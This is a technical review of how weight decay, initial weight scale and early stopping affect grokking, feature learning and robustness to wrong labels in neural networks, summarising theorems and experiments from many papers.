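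The alignment provably fades if the activation function has a low-order nonlinear component that is missing from the rule or has the opposite sign in it, and the output weights start above a threshold. It fades slowly. In one simulated case, the alignment fell approximately as t^(−1/4), so it halved only when the elapsed time had grown 16-fold. The test error did not rise, but levelled off at the value for lazy learning. Imai and colleagues also saw the alignment gradually fade and the output weights grow in networks with 500 and 1,000 hidden units.

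This mechanism does not explain the loss in Montanari and Urbani's main example, where φ has the same shape as the activation function. The loss there comes from training repeatedly on the same noisy examples. With unlimited fresh data, a network with small initial weights would reach full alignment.

### Adding weight decay

Montanari and Urbani note that their method could include weight decay, but they do not carry out the calculation. Because the first-layer weights have a fixed length, decay would affect only the output weights, whose growth makes overfitting possible.

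In their pure-noise formula, a grows at a rate of c/√m without decay. Adding a decay term −λa would make a settle at about c/(λ√m), which is far below √m if λ is much larger than 1/m. With 10,000 units, c = 0.22 and λ = 0.01, a would settle at about 0.2, too small to fit the noise. The same decay would reduce the output weights of fully aligned units by only about 2 per cent in the example with a rule of variance 1.4. This rough estimate, which is not a result of the full theory, suggests that a wide range of λ could prevent overfitting in wide networks without much loss of signal.

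Weight decay would also have to take effect before the network starts to fit the noise. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), which concerns delayed generalisation, gives the natural timescale of decay as 1/(ηλ) training steps.

In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) later derived equations similar to DMFT for networks with quadratic units and an L2 penalty on the weights. Their simulations showed overfitting during training. With noisy labels, their theory also predicts double descent in the final test error as the number of examples changes. However, the output weights in their main model are fixed, so the model cannot show whether weight decay stops them from growing.

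Weight decay has a different effect in quadratic networks. If W contains the first-layer weights, the output depends on them only through the matrix WWᵀ, and the sum of the squared weights equals the sum of this matrix's eigenvalues. None of these eigenvalues is negative, so their sum is the matrix's nuclear norm. Penalising this norm favours low-rank matrices, much as an L1 penalty favours sparse weights. *The Nuclear Route* (2025) points out that weight decay therefore favours solutions that a network with fewer hidden units could also represent.

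Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, included weight decay in both layers and added random noise to every training step. Their theory describes the final state of training, so it doesn't predict when overfitting starts. It predicts that the units align with the rule only if the dataset exceeds a critical size, and that the change at this size is abrupt. In simulations, a few units aligned strongly while most stayed close to their starting state. Göring and colleagues explain that the well-aligned units reduce the remaining error, which weakens the learning signal for the other units until decay dominates them.

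Even very weak weight decay can change which solution a feature-learning network reaches. In the linear student, an infinitesimal penalty leads to the same solution as gradient flow from zero weights. Osborne (2026), in *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks*, proves that this equivalence no longer holds when features change during training. The penalty then pulls the network away from the gradient-flow solution, which is especially harmful in pretrained networks whose starting weights already contain useful information.

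## What does weight decay do after the training data are fitted?

Weight decay acts from the first training step, so its effect is usually hard to tell apart from that of fitting the data. Grokking separates the two, because the network fits the training data long before it predicts well on new data. Whatever causes the late improvement must therefore act on a network that already gives the right answers on the training data.

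Alethea Power and colleagues drew attention to grokking in 2022 by training networks on modular arithmetic. Addition modulo 97 keeps only the remainder after division by 97, so 50 + 60 gives 13. A network learns from some of the 9,409 possible pairs of numbers and must predict the answers for the rest. It can answer every training pair correctly thousands of steps before it does well on the others.

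### From a lazy fit to smaller weights

Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues, in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023), trace grokking to large initial weights combined with weak decay. The network first fits the data lazily, while decay is too weak to matter, and this fit may generalise badly. Once the training error is close to zero, the gradient of the loss almost vanishes, and decay slowly moves the network towards a fit with smaller weights, which requires the features to change.

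Tanishq Kumar and colleagues (2024) emphasise the change from lazy to rich learning itself. In their account, the delay depends on how slowly the features change and how poorly the starting features match the task. According to *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, they could produce or remove grokking in polynomial regression, MNIST and modular addition by adjusting one parameter that controls laziness. Weight decay can drive the change in features, but some of their examples don't use it.

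In the earlier diagonal network, trained on the input (1, 2) with target 2, weight decay can improve predictions while the training error stays almost the same. From a start of s = 10, the effective weights first settle at (0.4, 0.8). The sum of the squared trainable weights is then about 400, because large values of u and v cancel. Weak decay shrinks these values until the effective weights are close to (0, 1) and the sum is about 1. The training prediction stays near 2, but the prediction for the new input (1, 0) falls from 0.4 to almost 0. If the target depends only on the second coordinate of the input, the test error therefore falls long after the training error.

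Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir prove in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) that training regression models with very weak decay generally has two phases. The weights first follow the path they would take without decay, until they reach a set of points where the gradient of the loss is zero. If the network can fit the data, these points are typically fitted solutions. Decay then pulls the weights towards zero. The gradient of the loss quickly counteracts any part of this pull that would spoil the fit, but nothing opposes the rest, so the weights slide along the set of fitted solutions in the direction that reduces their norm fastest.

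The speed of this slide is proportional to λ, so it takes a time of order 1/λ, or about 1/(ηλ) training steps. The proof requires the weights to stay bounded, so the result does not apply to classification, where the gradient is zero only at infinitely large weights.

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) prove in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* that for a general penalty of strength β, the slow phase takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηβ), the same timescale as for weight decay. Their theorem assumes that the loss near the starting weights is steep enough for training to fit the data without moving the weights far.

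A proof that the weights shrink slowly does not establish grokking unless it also shows that the early fit generalises badly and the late one generalises well. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) point out in *To Grok Grokking* that Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir show neither of these things about generalisation. Lyu and colleagues describe their results as provable grokking in several setups. Xu, Vardi and Safran object that Lyu and colleagues' general theorem guarantees only a solution that meets the first-order conditions for a smallest norm, and such a solution need not have the smallest norm.

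Wang and colleagues give a sufficient condition for delayed generalisation in a broad class of networks. The condition is that the training error becomes small while the network's output still varies too strongly between nearby inputs, and that training then stays near the fitted solutions long enough to reduce this variation.

### How leftover errors change the features

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* proposes a mechanism by which weight decay could change the features after fitting. The theory covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by q multiplies the output by q^D. A ReLU network with two layers of weights and no biases has D = 2. The loss is half the sum of squared errors plus the L2 penalty.

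Decay shrinks every weight at the rate λ, and therefore shrinks the output at the rate Dλ. Let e be the vector of training errors, meaning the outputs minus the targets y. Under gradient flow,

de/dt = −(K + DλI)e − Dλy

where K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) and I is the identity matrix. The last term keeps pushing the outputs below their targets. If K stays fixed, the error along an NTK eigenvector with eigenvalue κ settles at

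e = −Dλy/(κ + Dλ)

where e and y now stand for the components along that eigenvector. With D = 2 and λ = 0.01, about 2 per cent of the target remains unlearned if κ is 1, but 67 per cent if κ is 0.01. The network can still classify every training example correctly, because the right class only needs a higher output than the others.

These leftover errors then change the NTK. In the smallest network, f(x) = abx, the NTK for a training input of 1 is a² + b². If both weights are positive and the output is slightly too small, gradient descent raises both, so the NTK grows.

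For a two-layer ReLU network, the theory follows one direction that matters for the task. In modular addition, this direction corresponds to a wave of a particular frequency across the possible answers. The strength κ of the NTK along it changes according to

dκ/dt = −ce − 2λκ

where c measures how strongly correcting the error raises κ. In the smallest network, c equals 4ab. The theory assumes that c is positive and changes slowly, and that other directions interfere little. Since e is negative, the leftover error raises κ while decay lowers it.

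The error adjusts much faster than the kernel, so the theory replaces it with its settled value for the current κ:

dκ/dt = 2λ[cy/(κ + 2λ) − κ]

Because of the factor λ in front, the kernel changes over a time of order 1/λ. Each training step advances time in proportion to η, so the change takes about 1/(ηλ) steps. κ approaches √(λ² + cy) − λ along directions that the target uses and decays to zero along the others, where y is zero.

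Accuracy on new examples can jump even though κ changes smoothly. The network gets a new example right once the output for the correct class overtakes the highest wrong one. If many examples pass this point at similar values of κ, accuracy rises sharply. The theory represents this point by a single threshold, κ_g. Stronger decay lowers the level that κ approaches, so the network can generalise only if

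λ < (cy − κ_g²)/(2κ_g)

Just below this limit, κ grows very slowly as it nears the threshold, and the delay lengthens again. Even stronger decay leaves such large errors that the network cannot fit its training examples.

### Thousands of networks on one task

The largest experiment in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* tests these predictions on addition modulo 23. It uses 7,560 two-layer ReLU networks, one for each combination of 84 learning rates and 90 decay strengths. Each had 256 hidden units and trained for 24,000 steps on 368 of the 529 possible pairs. The table shows four of these networks.

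| Learning rate η | Decay λ | 1/(ηλ), in steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.000033 | 34,900 | Fitted the training pairs but did not generalise |
| 2.36 | 0.00012 | 3,600 | Reached 90% accuracy on new pairs at step 8,300 |
| 1.43 | 0.0012 | 560 | Reached 95% training accuracy, then fell to 20% |
| 28.7 | 0.00019 | 180 | Never fitted the training pairs |

In the network with the weakest decay, 1/(ηλ) was longer than the training run. The network with the highest learning rate failed instead because its steps were too large for stable training.

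Across the grid, the boundary between networks that only memorised and those that grokked roughly followed η ∝ 1/λ. Among the networks that grokked, the number of steps taken to reach 10 per cent accuracy on new pairs was proportional to 1/(ηλ).

According to the fitted theory, the network can generalise with weight decay up to λ = 0.0007 and can fit the training data with decay up to about 0.00084. These values assume a loss that averages the squared error over examples and outputs. The equations above use the sum, so 0.0007 corresponds to about 3 in them. Both limits are specific to this task and network, because they come from matching curves to the grid rather than from measuring the kernel, and every network started from the same random seed.

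The grid is better evidence for the timescale than for kernel growth as the mechanism. In the fitted curve, κ grows by only about 0.03 per cent before the network generalises, and the curve matches the observed times only with an extra factor of about 25. Many other slow processes would give a similar boundary.

Two smaller experiments test the mechanism more directly. In a network trained on addition modulo 97, the wave patterns in the NTK continued to sharpen up to step 20,000, well after training accuracy had levelled off. The other experiment used 40 pairs of networks with identical data and starting weights. For the first 3,000 steps, one network in each pair had an extra penalty that pulled its NTK towards that of a trained network. These networks reached 50 per cent accuracy on new examples after an average of about 13,500 steps, compared with 20,200 for the others. An early improvement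 in the kernel therefore shortens the delay, although the penalty may also have changed other aspects of training.

The paper also reports results for a grid of 1,890 small Transformers trained on the same modulo-23 task. Transformers are not homogeneous, so the derivation does not strictly apply to them, but the pattern was similar. They memorised at weak decay, grokked at intermediate decay, and failed at strong decay or high learning rates. Half of the Transformers that grokked had reached 80 per cent accuracy on new pairs by about 0.92/(ηλ) steps.

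### Many neurons, few directions

Weight decay can also reduce the number of distinct features in a wide network. Neurons that respond to the same combination of inputs act as a single neuron, so a network whose neurons align in a few directions behaves like a much narrower one. Researchers call this alignment "condensation". Small initial weights were already known to produce it. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) investigate whether decay can also produce it when the initial weights are large.

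Their main experiment trains a two-layer ReLU network with 200 neurons on four noiseless points from a curve that is flat in the middle and rises on both sides. The starting scale s is about 0.12, the learning rate η is 0.1 and the weight decay λ is 0.001, so 1/(ηλ) is 10,000 steps. Training lasts 80,000 steps and passes through three stages.

The loss reaches its minimum within 447 steps, while the neurons still point in widely scattered directions. Weight decay then keeps the error at a small value, as in the spectral theory.

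During compression, which lasts until about step 16,000, weight decay shrinks the neurons' contributions to the output. The NTK shrinks with them, at first approximately as e^(−2λt). A smaller NTK corrects errors more weakly, so the remaining error grows as e^(2λt). This is compatible with the spectral theory, in which κ falls if it starts above its final level.

During condensation, the sizes of the contributions hardly change, but the neurons turn towards a few common directions. The angles between neurons in each group shrink roughly exponentially. Decay shortens a neuron's weight vector without changing its direction, so the turning comes from the leftover error. Xu, Lin and colleagues prove that, with n training examples, this error can pull neurons towards at most 4n directions.

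Weight decay also balances the layers. Let δ be the difference between a neuron's squared output weight and the squared length of its input weight vector. Gradient flow alone never changes δ, but with weight decay δ shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt).

Xu, Lin and colleagues then compared three networks on the same four points. The network with large initial weights and no weight decay fitted the data quickly, but its neurons stayed scattered. Neurons formed two dominant groups in both the network with large initial weights and weight decay and the network with small initial weights (s = 0.005) and no decay.

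With large initial weights and weight decay, the network fits the data within a few hundred steps and condenses much later. With small initial weights alone, it condenses first and takes longer to fit the data. Under weight decay, every neuron that responds to at least one training example condenses, and the contributions of the others fade to zero, whereas small initial weights alone leave some weakly contributing neurons scattered.

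Condensed neurons may not match the true rule. When the target curve had three bends, the networks formed more groups of neurons than the target required, and weight decay visibly distorted the final curves. The condensation theorem assumes that the layers are already balanced and that the set of examples each neuron responds to no longer changes.

Xu, Lin and colleagues saw a similar effect in a two-layer Transformer trained to find a number in a sequence and add the two fixed amounts indicated by the symbols after it. They withheld two of the 16 possible symbol pairs from training. With a weight decay of 0.8, the rows of the attention weights aligned, and the network was far more accurate on the withheld pairs than with no decay. The comparison used one run per setting.

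### Grokking with fixed features

Xu, Vardi and Safran prove that grokking occurs in ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty. They use this result to challenge the idea that grokking requires feature learning, since training in ridge regression changes only the weights on fixed features.

This happens because only weight decay removes the initial weights in the linear student's frozen directions. Until it does, those weights make predictions for new inputs worse without affecting the training error.

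For independent Gaussian features, Xu, Vardi and Safran give an upper bound on the time the training error takes to fall and a lower bound on the time the test error takes. One of their experiments has 100 examples, 1,000 weights, a starting variance s² of 1, a learning rate of 1 and a decay of 0.0001. The bounds imply that the training error falls below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps, while the test error stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000. Halving the decay doubles the lower bound on the test error's time. The starting variance affects both times only through its logarithm. In this example, the guaranteed delay between the two disappears if s is below about 0.3.

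This proof shows that a delay proportional to 1/(ηλ) is not evidence of feature learning. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* acknowledges this and uses its NTK measurements to distinguish the two explanations. Xu, Vardi and Safran also trained both layers of a ReLU network on all-zero targets, and the delay depended on weight decay and initial scale in a similar way.

However, these experiments involve very little learning of a rule. In the linear ones, the teacher's weights have a squared length of 1, and each new input has an expected squared length of 1 spread over 1,000 dimensions. A model that always outputs zero would therefore have a test error of 0.001, well below the threshold of 0.01. The late improvement mainly reflects how long decay takes to erase the starting weights. In modular addition, by contrast, a network that had lost its starting weights but learned nothing would still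 perform at chance.

The proof also assumes noiseless labels. Xu, Vardi and Safran observed grokking in some cases that their theorem does not cover, but their method cannot guarantee that the model eventually generalises in those cases.

### Delays without decay

*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) proves that grokking can occur without weight decay. In its setup, each label is 1 or −1. One input, the core feature, equals the label multiplied by a small number α. The other d inputs are random and independent of the label. The model gives each random input a single weight but gives the core feature a product of two weights, uv.

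The random inputs have much larger values than the core feature, so their weights adapt first and fit most of the training labels by chance correlations. The core feature's contribution, θ = αuv, grows slowly because both α and the product are small. With n examples and d below n, it grows on a timescale of

1/(2α(1 − d/n))

For 400 examples, 360 random inputs and α = 0.01, this is 500 units of time. If θ starts at 0.01 and there is no weight decay, the theory predicts that the model reaches 95 per cent test accuracy after about 3,100 units.

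Decay makes this delay longer. With λ = 0.0001, the predicted time rises to about 3,900, and when λ is above roughly 0.00017 the model never reaches 95 per cent. Decay acts as an L1 penalty, as in the diagonal network, but here the penalty is λ|θ|/α, which is severe when α is small. A smaller starting value of θ also lengthens the delay, whereas in ridge regression a larger one did. The same learning curve can therefore have opposite causes, and varying λ and s is one way to tell them apart.

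This model is not overparameterised, since it has 362 weights for 400 examples. With more random inputs than examples and a very weak core feature, the model can fit every label using the random inputs alone. This leaves no error from which to learn the core feature, and test accuracy ends at chance level. The result from the 362-weight model shows that grokking does not always require weight decay, but it does not explain grokking in overparameterised networks.

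Notsawo and colleagues found that deep linear networks can generalise late on sparse or low-rank targets without any explicit penalty, because gradient descent in these networks already tends towards simple solutions.

### Decay without generalisation

Large initial weights with weak decay do not always lead to grokking. Notsawo and colleagues trained a linear model on a sparse rule, with too few examples to determine the weights. With an L2 penalty, the test error changed abruptly long after the model had fitted the data, but the model did not learn the rule, whatever the scale of the initial weights. The model did learn the rule when they used an L1 penalty instead.

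Weak decay brings a linear model to the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. That fit is usually not sparse, so training longer does not help recover a sparse rule. Decay improves predictions only if the fit with the smallest weights is close to the true rule. Whether it is close depends on the architecture as well as the data, since the same penalty leads to sparse fits in a diagonal network.

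The size of the weights is also an unreliable sign of progress. Notsawo and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 97 with an L1 penalty instead of weight decay. The networks grokked while the sum of their squared weights increased.

### Why the smallest weights may require a large start

Weight decay may not lead to the fit with the smallest weights, even if that fit is the desired one. Gradient descent can stop at a spurious local minimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the penalised loss although a better solution exists elsewhere. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, study how common these minima are in two-layer ReLU networks.

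They divide all possible weight settings into regions. Within a region, each hidden unit responds to a fixed set of training examples and its output weight has a fixed sign. For n examples with d inputs each, they prove that almost every region contains a best solution and no spurious local minimum if the number of hidden units exceeds the order of

min(n^d, 2^n)

multiplied by a logarithmic factor. For 20 examples with 10 inputs, 2^n is already about a million. Without decay, a number of units of order n/d is enough to make regions with spurious minima rare.

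Weight decay makes the problem harder because many weight settings fit the data but very few of them have the smallest norm. A best solution needs at most n + 1 active units, each responding to a particular set of examples. A randomly chosen region is likely to include units for all of these sets only if the network has enough units to cover nearly every possible set.

Boursier and colleagues prove that networks sometimes need to be this wide. If all training inputs are at right angles to one another, each hidden unit responds to the same examples throughout training. With 20 positive and 20 negative labels on such inputs, a network with 10,000 hidden units has a less than 1 per cent chance of reaching a best solution, whatever the scale of its initial weights, so large initial weights are not sufficient. It is unclear how much worse the solutions of narrower networks are, and those solutions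 may still generalise well.

The scale of the initial weights matters because it determines where the network is when decay starts to change it slowly. If the initial weights are large, the hidden units still point in nearly random directions when the network has fitted the data. Decay then starts from an almost random region, which is likely to be a good one if the network is wide enough. Boursier and colleagues support this argument with experiments but do not prove it.

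When the initial weights are small, the units align before the network fits the data, so the region is no longer random. Boursier and colleagues construct datasets on which this alignment provably prevents weight decay from finding the smallest weights that fit the data. Each example's label is its dot product with a fixed vector. If the initial weights are small enough and the decay is very weak, all active units align in one direction, close to that vector. A network with units in two directions could fit the same labels with smaller weights, but weight decay does not reach that solution, even in arbitrarily wide networks.

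In experiments on such data with 100 hidden units, networks with large initial weights fitted the labels after about 1,000 passes through the data, but they kept a full range of directions until weight decay reduced it at about 10 million passes. Networks with small initial weights used fewer directions within the first 1,000 passes and ended with larger weights than the networks that started large. Weight decay did not replace their simpler representation with the one that had the smaller norm.

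## Do these choices protect against wrong labels?

The Gaussian noise in the linear model changes every label slightly, whereas mislabelling leaves most labels exactly right and makes the rest completely wrong. An overparameterised network can usually fit all the labels, including the wrong ones. Whether it learns the correct labels first, and how much harm fitting the wrong ones does, depends largely on how similar the training inputs are.

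### Why correct labels can come first

In *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak study inputs that form tight clusters. Every input has length 1 and lies within ε₀ of one of K cluster centres. All inputs in a cluster belong to the same class. Each class is a number between −1 and 1, and different classes are at least δ apart. At most a fraction ρ of the labels in each cluster are wrong. The network has one hidden layer with smooth activation functions and fixed output weights, and gradient descent on the squared error trains the first layer.

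Similar inputs have similar gradients, so a step that raises the output for one image also raises it for its neighbours. Suppose a cluster contains 100 nearly identical images, 90 with the correct label 1 and 10 with the wrong label −1. The outputs for all 100 first move together towards the average label, 0.8. This is closer to 1 than to −1, so the network classifies all 100 images correctly, including the ten with wrong labels. To fit the wrong labels, the network would have to amplify the tiny differences between the images. This takes much longer because the NTK has very small eigenvalues for such differences.

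The theorem requires ρ to be at most δ/8, ε₀ to be at most of order 1/K², and the number of weights to exceed roughly K⁴. With high probability, gradient descent then reaches a point where the network assigns every training input to its correct class. The guarantee allows up to 25 per cent wrong labels with two classes at −1 and 1, but less than 3 per cent with ten evenly spaced classes, because they are closer together in the same interval.

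The proof also shows that the weights must move a distance of order δ/ε₀ to give two inputs ε₀ apart outputs that differ by δ. For labels of −1 and 1, ignoring constants, that distance is about 200 if the inputs are 0.01 apart and 20 if they are 0.1 apart. The distance needed to fit all the wrong labels also grows with the square root of their number, whereas learning the correct labels takes a distance of only about √K. If the inputs within each cluster are identical, the network can never fit the wrong labels and needs no early stopping.

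This guarantee covers the training inputs but not new ones. It also doesn't support using small initial weights, because the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1, an ordinary scale for this network, and the protection comes from the weights staying near their starting values.

Early stopping can work far beyond the theorem's limits. *Understanding Generalization of Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (Hu, Li and Yu, 2019) cites an MNIST experiment by Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak in which early stopping gave 90 per cent test accuracy although 90 per cent of the training labels were corrupted. If the corrupted labels were replaced at random from all ten classes, some would be correct by chance. About 19 per cent of the images of each digit would then have the right label and about 9 per cent would have each wrong one, so the correct label would still be the most common.

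### Penalising distance from the start

If fitting wrong labels requires the weights to move far, a penalty on that distance should discourage it. Hu and colleagues add (g/2)‖w − w₀‖² to half the sum of squared errors, where w₀ contains the starting weights and g is the strength of the penalty. For a wide network that learns lazily and has an initial output of zero, they prove that training converges to

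f(x) = k(x)(K + gI)⁻¹y

Here K is the NTK matrix for the training inputs, k(x) contains the NTK values between the new input x and the training inputs, and y contains the noisy labels. As in the linear student with weight decay, the network fits a fraction κ/(κ + g) of the component of y along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue κ. Patterns that many similar examples share tend to lie along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, whereas isolated label errors lie mostly along those with small eigenvalues.

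Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero instead. In a lazy network, this shrinks the random starting features and therefore the NTK, while the distance penalty preserves both. The distance penalty also preserves any arbitrary function that the network computes at the start. Hu and colleagues removed this function with antisymmetrical initialisation, which improved performance.

Their guarantee extends to new data, to networks of any depth and to inputs without clusters, but the proof covers only lazy learning. For two classes, it allows any probability p below one half that a label is flipped. The error bound grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2p), which is 5 when 40 per cent of labels are wrong. The bound still tends to zero as the number of examples grows if the kernel can represent the true labels with a sufficiently small norm.

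In a test on 1,000 MNIST images of 5s and 8s, the distance penalty gave much higher test accuracy than unpenalised gradient descent and about the same as early stopping. Hu and colleagues also gave each training example an extra trainable number that could absorb part of its label, and discarded these numbers after training. In the lazy theory, this method and the distance penalty produce the same network weights at every step. But on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars with 20 per cent of the labels flipped, the extra numbers worked better than the distance penalty and beat early stopping by about one percentage point. Stochastic gradient descent and the network's limited width may explain why the two methods differed.

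### When fitting wrong labels does no harm

A network can also fit every wrong label and still predict well. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022) prove this in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity* for two classes centred at c and −c in d dimensions. Each input is one of these centres plus a random vector, and a small fraction q of the labels are wrong. Gradient descent trains the first layer of a network with one hidden layer, without weight decay.

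A linear classifier that multiplies each training input by its label and sums the results shows why this is possible. Suppose there are 100 examples in 100,000 dimensions, ten of them with wrong labels, that ‖c‖² is 100 and that each random component has variance 1. For a training example with a wrong label, its own term in the sum adds about 100,000 to the score for the wrong class. The direction that separates the classes adds only about 8,000 for the right one, so the classifier fits the wrong label. A new input has no term of its own in the sum. The class direction still contributes about 8,000, while chance overlaps with the training inputs typically contribute about 3,300, so the classifier is wrong on fewer than 1 per cent of new inputs.

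For n training examples, the theorem gives a test error of at most

q + 2 exp(−n‖c‖⁴/(Cd))

where C is a constant and the term q comes from errors in the test labels. The proof shows that the loss falls at a similar rate on every example, so the wrong labels never dominate training.

The number of dimensions must exceed both n‖c‖² and n² ln n by a large constant factor. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so n² alone is 3.6 billion, but each image has only 784 pixels. With so many inputs in so few dimensions, fitting one wrong label can also change the predictions for nearby inputs.

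The proof also requires extremely small initial weights. For a network with m hidden units and d inputs, the initialisation scale s must be at most η/√(md), and the learning rate η must be below about 1/d². With 100 hidden units and 100,000 inputs, s can be no larger than about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The first training step is then larger than the initial weights, so the network is far from lazy learning. Frei and colleagues do not prove that larger initial weights would be harmful.

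### Unlearning wrong answers

Researchers can use modular arithmetic to check whether a network has learned a rule or merely stored the answers. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks on modular addition after replacing some of the training answers with random ones. In one set of runs, the training set contained half of all possible pairs, and 35 per cent of its answers were corrupted.

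Without weight decay, accuracy was close to 100 per cent on both the corrupted training set and new pairs. The network had learned the rule and also memorised the wrong labels. With enough decay, accuracy on new pairs stayed at 100 per cent but training accuracy fell to about 65 per cent, because the network now gave the true answers for the corrupted pairs. With this much decay, the network first fitted the whole training set and grokked the rule, then abruptly lost the memorised errors.

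Doshi and colleagues traced the two abilities to different neurons. The weights of neurons that carry the rule follow a wave of a single frequency, while those of memorising neurons are irregular. Removing the most irregular neurons first lowered accuracy on the corrupted answers but left test accuracy high, whereas removing the most regular neurons first lowered test accuracy. Weight decay turned almost all the memorising neurons into regular ones. A plausible reason is that weights that carry the rule help with thousands of pairs, while weights that store a wrong answer help with only one.

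This protection has limits. With very little data or very many wrong answers, the networks memorised the training set and performed at chance on new pairs. With very strong decay, they learned the rule but then lost it as their weights shrank towards zero.

### When wrong labels come first

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found that networks memorised wrong answers slightly faster than correct ones at the start of training. They trained the networks on addition modulo 113, using half of all pairs and computing each gradient from the whole training set. The result held for several optimisers, and both for networks large enough to fit every label and for networks too small to do so. The difference in speed was largest when few labels were wrong.

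Liu and Lu explain this effect by the gradient. Early in training, the correct and wrong labels pull the weights in partly opposing directions, but each step still reduces the loss on both, and the average reduction per example is larger for the wrong labels. They expect the effect to weaken or disappear with small batches, because each batch contains different wrong labels.

The modular-addition results are compatible with the early-stopping theorem, mainly because the theorem assumes that similar inputs form clusters with the same label. Modular addition has no such clusters. Two pairs that share only one number always have different correct answers (50 + 60 and 50 + 61, for example, differ by one), so a wrong answer does not stand out from its neighbours until the network has found the rule. The experiments also used adaptive optimisers and a different loss. Full-batch training cannot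 by itself explain the apparent conflict, because the theorem assumes it too.

Liu and Lu report the same order on MNIST, but this evidence is weak. With 5 per cent wrong labels, accuracy after one pass was 10.87 per cent on the wrong labels and 2.86 per cent on the correct ones. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes, as in the arithmetic task, a network that is right on 2.86 per cent of images will match 10.8 per cent of the wrong labels by chance, so these figures do not show that the network had memorised any of them. After the second pass, accuracy was 46.29 per cent on the correct labels and 6.47 per cent on the wrong ones.

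In modular addition, the order of learning matters in practice. The networks grokked, so stopping early would have left them with the errors memorised and the rule not yet learned. Larger weight decay again usually made the AdamW networks generalise sooner.

Even networks with poor test accuracy could contain the rule. Liu and Lu trained ReLU networks on data in which 80 per cent of the answers were wrong, then kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights. This raised test accuracy to nearly 100 per cent. Removing whole neurons helped much less, which suggests that individual neurons mixed the rule with memorised answers. Doshi and colleagues found the two in separate neurons in networks with quadratic units, but that may not be typical. Filtering by frequency requires knowing in advance that the rule consists of waves.

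### How much does ordinary decay help?

*Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) compares ordinary decay with a version that acts on the singular values of each weight matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches inputs along different directions. Ordinary decay shrinks all the singular values by the same fraction, while spectral decay subtracts about the same amount from each. If ηλ is 0.01, ordinary decay reduces singular values of 10 and 0.1 to 9.9 and 0.099, and spectral decay to 9.99 and 0.09. Spectral decay therefore suppresses weak directions more than ordinary decay does, and the matrix comes to depend on fewer directions.

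They replaced up to 60 per cent of the training labels at random. They trained a fully connected network with 15 million weights and a recurrent network, which reads each image row by row, on 3,000 MNIST images for 60 passes. They also fine-tuned the upper layers of BERT, a pretrained language model with 110 million weights, for 25 passes on four text-classification tasks. The table gives the accuracy on correctly labelled test data when 60 per cent of the training labels were replaced, averaged over five random replacements.

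| Model and task | No penalty | Squared penalty | Spectral decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 45.71% | 45.78% | 63.56% |
| Recurrent, MNIST | 51.65% | 51.20% | 65.60% |
| BERT, AG News | 44.05% | 78.40% | 81.07% |
| BERT, DBpedia | 73.74% | 96.65% | 97.88% |
| BERT, Yahoo Answers | 40.95% | 61.34% | 65.93% |
| BERT, Yelp reviews | 29.76% | 38.62% | 42.78% |

On MNIST, ordinary weight decay (the squared penalty) made practically no difference. Spectral decay was 17.78 percentage points better in the fully connected network. This advantage depended on the amount of noise. With 10 per cent wrong labels, spectral decay did no better than training without a penalty.

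For BERT, the squared penalty acts on the distance from the pretrained weights rather than from zero. It raised accuracy on AG News by more than 34 points, while spectral decay of the same distance added less than 3. The largest advantage of spectral decay on any BERT task was 4.59 points. The BERT results therefore support penalising distance from a useful starting point, as in the method of Hu and colleagues, but they do not show that ordinary weight decay protects against wrong labels.

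The MNIST result also has a narrow scope. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain it, because Andriianov and colleagues chose the decay strengths using correctly labelled validation data. However, they evaluated every network after 60 passes over a small dataset, which may be too few for decay to remove memorised errors. In modular addition, decay removed such errors only after the network had fitted them.

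### Giving each example room for its error

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Training under Label Noise by Over-parameterization*, use tiny starting values in a different way. They add a correction to the network's output for each training example,

f(x_i) + u_i² − v_i²

where u_i and v_i contain one trainable number per class. These numbers start with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁸ and have no weight decay. After training, only the network remains.

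The correction has the same form as an effective weight in a diagonal linear network, so it grows at a rate proportional to its size. If the network soon learns to predict an example's label, the correction has little time to grow. If the label keeps conflicting with what the network has learned from other examples, the correction grows exponentially and accounts for the error. Starting the correction near zero therefore acts like an L1 penalty, which favours large corrections for a few examples. The additional numbers used by Hu and colleagues act like a squared penalty, which tends to spread small corrections over many examples.

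Liu and colleagues prove that, under a strict condition, the method can separate the errors from the true signal exactly in a linear model of a lazy network. If the model can vary its outputs on 50,000 examples along only ten independent directions, the theorem covers at most 35 wrong labels, even in the most favourable case. Unlike a real network, the model in the proof is also too restricted to fit arbitrary wrong labels.

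The experiments far exceeded this limit. The table gives CIFAR-10 test accuracy for a 34-layer ResNet trained on data with random label changes. ELR is a competing method that corrects labels during training.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Per-example corrections | ELR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86.32% | 93.18% | 91.16% |
| 40% | 82.65% | 90.09% | 89.15% |
| 60% | 76.15% | 86.76% | 86.12% |
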